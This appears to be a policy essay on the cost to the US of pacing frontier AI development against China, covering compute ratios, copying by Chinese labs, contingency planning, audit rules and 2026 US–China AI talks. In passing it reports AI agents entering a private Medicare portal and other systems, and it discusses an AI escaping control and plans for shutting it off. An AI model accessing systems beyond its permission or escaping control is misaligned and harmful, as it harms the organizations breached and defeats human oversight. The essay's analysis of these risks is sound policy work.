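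The claim about slowing down has the firmest support because it depends least on particular numbers. A rival can't reciprocate a slowdown it doesn't know about. The claim that a close race is dangerous is also plausible, but nobody knows whether AI has passed the point at which publicity does more harm than secrecy. The claim that a large gap reduces the danger is the weakest when applied to the United States and China. In these models, a laggard can work faster or give up, but it can't attack its rival, for example by bombing a data center. A government that learned it was hopelessly behind might stop cutting corners but start planning such an attack.

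No one has tested these predictions properly. The models mostly describe two identical companies, with numbers chosen to illustrate a mechanism. Fernández Domingos and Han had real people race each other, but both players saw the same information, so the experiment can't show whether hiding a rival's progress would have made them more careful. Repeating it with some players unable to see their opponent's position would cost little and would give governments, which now rely on instinct, the first direct evidence on this question.

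## What slowing down would cost the US and how to insure against surprise

Governments have to choose a pace for AI development without knowing exactly how close their rivals are. Chips are easier to count than months of progress, so they are a better starting point for estimating what a country would lose by slowing down. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an analysis for the research group Forethought, Parrack (2026) assumes that pacing would make AI safer and examines how it would affect American national security. Companies would cap the compute they use for research but keep selling their existing models. Parrack concludes that US national security could withstand this, because the country's real advantage over China is a lead of several years in compute, not a lead of a few months in research.

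### The price in computing power

Parrack estimates that the United States has nine times as much AI compute as China, and that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Extra compute speeds up research because a laboratory can run more experiments at once and put more AI systems to work as researchers. But some experiments have to wait for the results of others, so 3.5 times the compute gives only about 1.9 times the speed. That is close to a square root, since the square root of 3.5 is 1.87:

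speed advantage = √(compute advantage)

Under this rule, a laboratory needs four times as much compute to work twice as fast.

Suppose the Chinese laboratory has 1 unit of compute and uses all of it for research, while the American one has 3.5 units. The American laboratory could match its rival's speed with 29 percent of its compute and use the other 71 percent for safety work, security and customers. Its research would then run at 53 percent of its top speed. If it used 2 units, or 57 percent, for research, it would still be 1.4 times as fast as its rival, and its lead would keep growing. A Chinese laboratory also has customers to serve, and if it used only half its compute for research, the American one could match it with 14 percent of its own.

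Parrack also argues that the United States would have roughly 17 times China's compute left for deployment, which means running finished models for businesses, the public and the armed forces. Let China have 1 unit and the United States 9. If China puts half a unit into research, it has half a unit left to deploy. An American laboratory can match the Chinese research with half a unit of its own, which leaves the country 8.5 units, or 17 times what China has left. (This is only 8.5 times China's total.) Several American laboratories compete at the frontier, however, and each might want to keep up. If n of them each spend half a unit, the ratio is

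(9 − 0.5n) / 0.5 = 18 − n

Five laboratories would reduce it from 17 to 13, so for the country as a whole, duplicated research is a small expense.

Nine to one is near the top of the range of estimates. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gave the United States 77 percent of the world's compute and China 12 percent, a ratio of about 6.4. Dan Wang puts it at roughly seven in the Hoover Institution's *America and China*, while Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts it at ten. Parrack's conclusion still holds at seven to one. The United States would then have 13 times as much compute left for deployment as China if one laboratory matched China, and 9 times as much if five did.

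The value of this deployed compute is harder to estimate. Parrack expects it to give the United States at least nine times as many AI workers as China, enough to put several AI defenders against every Chinese AI attacker. RAND similarly thought that China's shortage of compute limits how widely it can use AI at home and sell it abroad. But having more defenders doesn't guarantee safety, because an attacker may need only one flaw that they missed. China also has more factories, and AI workers can't replace the ones the United States lacks.

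Pacing could delay progress less than calculated if it prevents accidents. Parrack points out that failed training runs, forced pauses and a canceled release have already set OpenAI back by weeks to months. Its agents also got into a private Medicare statistics portal, an Australian parks app and other systems, and the company has notified more than 100 organizations of misbehavior by its agents. A company that works at full speed but loses two months of every year to such setbacks makes as much progress as one that works at 83 percent of full speed without them. Mild pacing might therefore cause no net delay, but a company that slowed to 53 percent would lose far more time than it saved.

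### If China pools its chips or gets more of them

Parrack considers what would happen if China pooled its compute and the United States couldn't. Beijing could order its companies to work together, whereas American companies compete and have to worry about antitrust law. If two equal Chinese laboratories merged their compute, the American laboratory's compute advantage would fall from 3.5 times to 1.75 times, and it would be only 1.3 times as fast as they were. If four merged, it would be slightly slower.

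A pooled Chinese project would also undermine Parrack's claim that each American laboratory could match half of China's compute with a small fraction of its own. On the AI Futures Project's older estimate of OpenAI's compute, the company would need between half and all of its chips to keep up. The United States as a whole would still have plenty of compute, but no single company would have much to spare. The United States could pool its compute too, and with nine times as much as China it would move three times as fast. But pooling would take time to arrange and would concentrate power.

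Export controls could also fail. If China's compute tripled while America's stayed the same, a leading American laboratory would have only 1.17 times as much compute as its Chinese rival, and would have to devote 86 percent of it to research to keep up. China is unlikely to achieve this with its own chips soon, partly because the most advanced factories depend on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML has ever made. But it could buy, smuggle or rent foreign chips.

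Chinese companies' renting of American compute could distort the estimate most. If they rent as much as Epoch AI's low figure, the US has about 6.5 times as much compute as China, not 9 times. If they rent as much as its high figure, the two countries could use about the same amount. China would then be renting over 40 percent of America's AI chips, which is hard to believe, but a government shouldn't base its plans on a ratio this uncertain.

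Washington has begun to close this route. On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centers where Chinese companies rent computing power. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterward that Nvidia's H200 was still the best chip China could buy with a license, and that China had ordered few of them (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Low demand offers little protection because China could order more at any time. How much the US would lose by pacing development depends on these controls, so a government that slowed its companies while selling China better chips would be giving up its lead in two ways.

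### If the lead is lost, and whether the square root holds

China might also overtake the United States because American officials misjudged its progress or noticed it too late. If Parrack is right about how much compute speeds up progress, the United States could recover. Suppose China is ahead by three months of its own progress. An American laboratory that returns to full speed makes as much progress in one month as China makes in 1.87, so it closes the gap by 0.87 months each month and catches up in about three and a half months.

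Some supporters of racing, such as Chris Brose, president of the defense company Anduril, argue that a country that falls behind in AI may never recover because better AI helps build better AI (quoted in Thiessen, 2026, *The AI danger that matters most?*).

Parrack's figure of 1.9 applies only when the two sides' AI is equally capable, so Brose could be right if the leader's AI were good enough. If a superior model sped up Chinese research by a factor of 1.5, the United States would still gain ground, because 1.9 is more than 1.5. If the model doubled the speed of Chinese research, the American laboratory would fall further behind even if it used all its chips. The danger therefore depends on how much a lead of a few months speeds up research, which nobody has measured for both countries. The same effect would help the United States as long as it stayed ahead, because a laboratory with better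 AI could match its rival with less than 29 percent of its compute.

The square root itself may be wrong. If talented people and good ideas hold research back, extra chips add less than the rule predicts. If AI does more of the work, extra chips supply researchers as well as experiments and might add more. The next table replaces the square root (an exponent of 0.5) with other powers of the compute advantage:

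| Exponent | American speed advantage with 3.5 times the compute | Share of its top speed at which it matches China | Time to make up three months of Chinese progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 69% | 6.6 months |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 53% | 3.4 months |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 42% | 2.1 months |

Whatever the exponent is, the American laboratory needs 29 percent of its compute to match the Chinese one, because equal compute gives equal speed. So the claim that the United States can keep pace with under a third of its compute does not depend on the square root, though the claim that it could recover quickly from a mistake does.

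The historical record is a bigger problem for the estimate. Chinese models have trailed by about the same number of months since 2023. If American laboratories had been 1.9 times as fast throughout, their lead would have grown by five or six months every year. CNAS (2025) also expected the capability gap to widen as export controls took effect. Because of the recent acceleration, each month of lead now represents more progress, but that can't explain why the lead didn't grow in the earlier years.

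Either compute has sped up AI development less than Parrack's rule implies, or Chinese companies have made up the difference by copying. If compute has less effect on speed, the United States is less able to recover from a surprise. If Chinese companies have been copying, pacing would set the United States back less than Parrack's arithmetic suggests.

### How American pacing could slow China

The AI Futures Project relies on this second explanation. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, argue that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because they would have weaker models to distill and worse algorithms and models to steal.

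How quickly China would catch up if the United States slowed down depends on how much of China's progress comes from the United States. Suppose the United States leads by six months, both countries have been improving at the same speed, and American companies now halve their speed. If none of China's progress depends on American progress, China catches up in a year. If half does, China slows by a quarter and catches up in two years. If four fifths does, it takes five years. The longer estimates are too optimistic for the United States, because China would have less left to copy as it caught up and would have to rely more on its own research. Chinese companies could also keep learning for a while from models already on sale.

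Nobody knows which of these cases is closest to the truth. *America First*, an essay that supports the idea, calls its own argument speculation and notes that Chinese laboratories invented several techniques that American ones now use. It proposes measuring how much of each new foreign model's ability comes from American models. The answer would matter a great deal to Washington because it could change the time available for safety work from one year to several.

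*America First* also suggests that American companies could preserve their lead by slowing the release of new capabilities more than they slow internal research. But this would leave the public exposed to the systems that companies test in private, as the Hugging Face attack showed.

The strictness of the rules also matters. Lifland and colleagues suggest, as an example, that a company might have to use at least 70 percent of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for published safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for making models more capable. By Parrack's arithmetic, an American laboratory needs 14 percent to match a Chinese one that spends half its compute on research. With 5 percent, it would work at about 60 percent of the Chinese laboratory's speed. The United States could keep to such a rule for only a limited time unless much of China's progress comes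 from copying or China agrees to slow down too.

### Preparing for the worst

Officials can't wait for these numbers before they make plans. In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (2025), Chorev and Predd of RAND observe that events have repeatedly overturned presidents' strategies. The attacks of September 11 ended George W. Bush's plan to reduce American commitments abroad, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine ruined the Biden administration's hope for stable relations with Moscow. Officials could foresee many of the underlying trends but didn't plan for the most difficult forms those trends might take. Chorev and Predd argue that since nobody can predict AI's path, the government should prepare for crises that could come within this decade, whether or not it expects AI to advance quickly, even though the need for some measures will be obvious only in hindsight.

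Assuming the worst can lead in opposite directions. Someone who assumes the worst about China will want to race, and someone who assumes the worst about AI will want to stop. The missile gap showed how expensive a wrong assumption can be. The advice is most useful for choosing precautions that would help in several bad cases and do little harm if none of them happens. A comparison of five policies shows the difference:

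| Policy | If China is secretly ahead | If an American AI escapes control | If neither happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure the laboratories | China can't add American methods to its own | Tighter access also helps contain the AI | The lead is safer |
| Track chips and capabilities | Officials learn of it sooner | Officials know which systems could do this | Plans rest on better figures |
| Protect power grids and networks | Chinese AI does less damage | The escaped AI does less damage | Ordinary hackers do less damage |
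| Start a crash program | The country may catch up | The accident is more likely | It may start a race |
| Stop all development | The country falls further behind | The accident is less likely | Benefits arrive later |

The first three policies help in every column, so people who disagree about racing could support them all. They still cost money, and tight security slows researchers' work. Parrack considers security especially urgent and, citing RAND's work, argues that the companies are not on course to protect themselves against a foreign government and will probably need official help. Slower development would give them time to improve their security before they have something even more valuable to steal.

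Mitre (2025), a vice president at RAND, asked a Senate subcommittee in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* what the government would do if a company announced a model equal to a million programmers, each as good as the best 1 percent of people. Such a model might enable a first cyberattack so effective that the victim couldn't respond. It might also change the military balance more gradually, teach amateurs to make dangerous weapons, or act on its own. The pursuit of AGI might itself make the world less stable. Mitre wanted officials to understand the technology, experiment with its military uses, and write emergency plans, especially for a loss of control over AI or a Chinese lead.

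The two plans would overlap because both emergencies require officials who can quickly confirm what has happened, warn the operators of important networks, and have the authority to direct the country's compute. After a loss of control, officials would need to know which data centers were running the system and who could switch them off. After a Chinese breakthrough, they would need to decide whether to speed up, and by how much, before frightened members of Congress made the decision for them. Practicing the plans would make the government less likely to mistake an impressive product launch for a decisive advantage.

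Parrack's estimate makes CNAS's proposal to copy or steal AGI after a Chinese breakthrough more credible, because a country with nine times the compute could run nine times as many copies of a stolen model, though it would still have to get the model in time. CNAS also proposes rehearsing how to stop China from building AGI. This is much riskier than planning to recover from a Chinese lead, because if Beijing learned of the rehearsal, it could see it as preparation for an attack.

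### When to speed up again

A government might speed up because development has become safer or because China has come too close. These reasons need separate rules, since in the second case the danger that justified the slowdown is still there.

Lifland and colleagues offer several ways to adjust the pace as safety improves. The government could measure the capability of frontier models, partly with private tests that companies can't prepare for, and raise or lower the required shares of compute as it learned more. Or it could let companies automate AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier, and relax the limit over time. They prefer setting a maximum level of risk, though this would take longer to prepare. Independent assessors would judge each company, and companies could advance when they had strong evidence that doing so was safe.

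A limit on risk rewards safety directly, so a company might choose a safer method even if it were ten times less efficient. A limit on compute would give it little reason to do that. But the level of the risk limit matters a great deal. Lifland and colleagues give the example of less than 1 percent existential risk per month. A company that stayed just under that limit would run a risk of about 11 percent over a year, which few people would accept from any other industry. Nobody can yet measure such risks well enough to tell 1 percent from 3 percent.

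A rule for responding to China has to allow for delay. Suppose China gains half a month on the United States every month, officials need four months to be sure of it, and companies need another two to move their chips back to research. The United States would lose three months of its lead before it sped up, so to keep any lead, the government would have to act while it was still more than three months ahead. It could wait longer if it had better intelligence or if companies could quickly take chips back from customers. The second possibility is a good reason to slow down by shifting compute to deployment instead of buying less of it.

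Parrack suggests setting American research spending at a multiple of China's, such as double. The idea is sensible, but the government would need to know what China spends, and China has good reason to hide it. The government could more safely set the pace by several signs together, such as Chinese results on private tests, known chip purchases and evidence of large training runs. It should also publish at least part of the rule. Beijing would have less reason to exploit the slowdown if it knew that catching up would make American companies speed up again.

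### What inspectors could check

Lifland and colleagues think the American government could require its companies to slow down today with almost no preparation, though preparation would make the policy cheaper and more effective. They suggest starting with the simplest rule, a temporary pause in which companies use all their compute to serve outside customers, and moving on to better ones. Outside auditors with extensive access would enforce the rules, some of which are much easier to check than others:

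| Rule | What auditors would check | A likely way to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| All compute serves outside customers | Whether any chips are developing new models | Pay a customer to do the research |
| Fixed minimums for customers and published safety work | How the company divides its compute, and what it publishes | Present capability research as safety work |
| Only older models may automate research | Which models researchers use, and for what | Disguise research as ordinary use |
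| A maximum level of risk | Whether the assessors' reasoning is sound | Pick lenient assessors |

The word "outside" in the first rule matters because a company can improve a model by running it on a huge number of practice problems and training it on the best answers. A technician could mistake much of that work for serving customers, so auditors would have to confirm that the answers went to real customers and not back into training.

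Requiring a company to publish nearly all the code and results from its safety research solves a similar problem. Auditors don't have to decide whether each project makes AI safer or just more capable, because the company would have little reason to use a quarter of its compute on capability research that it must share with competitors. However, publication would also share any capability discoveries with China.

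All this would be harder between countries. US law could require American companies to admit auditors, but neither the United States nor China has agreed to let the other's inspectors into its laboratories. Lifland and colleagues think most of their rules could also work internationally, with some changes, and they want domestic limits to lead to an international agreement as early as possible.

An agreement could begin with the facts that are easiest to confirm, such as the locations of large data centers and the number of chips in each. Inspectors could then check whether a declared center was serving customers, and they wouldn't have to learn how its models worked. They could still miss small secret projects, but such a project couldn't easily overtake the leading developers unless it had much better algorithms. Inspectors could therefore make large-scale cheating difficult without finding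 every chip.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

The two governments began to talk about AI in 2026 but have described the talks differently. After President Trump met President Xi in Beijing in May, the White House published a fact sheet that covered soybeans, beef and 200 Boeing aircraft but did not mention AI. Two days later the Chinese foreign ministry said the leaders had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent gave a narrower account, saying the countries would "set up a protocol" to keep AI models away from nonstate actors, CFR reported.

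The US and Chinese accounts matched more closely when Xi visited Washington in September. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for reporting incidents. China's State Council used almost the same words but called it an "AI Dialogue"; *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements. The Chinese foreign ministry also said that the two militaries would sign a memorandum on crisis communications, according to Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

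In a speech on 10 November, nine days before the next summit, Bessent said the US wanted the two governments to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release and alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue involved no commitment to slow AI development. A week later, the governments had not made public who would staff the alert channel or how they would respond to an alert, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported. It was therefore unclear whether an incident like the attack on Hugging Face would require a call to Beijing.

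The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that they had discussed superintelligence and thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that they hadn't defined "minimum", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day Bessent announced that both presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. This was more specific but still imprecise, because he spoke first of "any military decisions" and then of the much narrower "major military actions", according to AsiaOne.

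The official Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting doesn't mention this military agreement. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the countries should work more closely to guard against AI's risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". Xinhua presents this as Xi's proposal, but lists an action plan for stable relations as something both sides agreed on. An agreement that only one government has described is a weak basis for planning, although the omission doesn't prove that Bessent was wrong.

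Each country would also struggle to check whether the other kept a human involved. An officer who approves hundreds of targets a day on a computer's advice is involved in each decision without really making it, and satellite images can't show whether that is happening. The pledge could still reduce the risk of an accidental war if both militaries trained their officers to follow it, but it wouldn't slow the development of more capable models.

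The incident channel may be more useful for pacing. At present it would carry only bad news, but the governments could also use it to announce that a laboratory had delayed a training run or held back a model. Each government would need some proof to believe the other's messages. Sharing test methods could help, because governments that measure capability the same way could at least agree on what a limit means.

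Neither president has promised to go slower. On the day of the Shenzhen summit, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Xi's position is easier for China to take because it is behind, and any shared limit on frontier AI would bind American companies first. Washington tightened its chip restrictions three days before the summit. These restrictions make it easier for the US to slow down, but to Beijing they look like an attempt to hold China back. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the chip dispute was still unresolved after the summit. The presidents are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, with tariffs as their main unfinished business.
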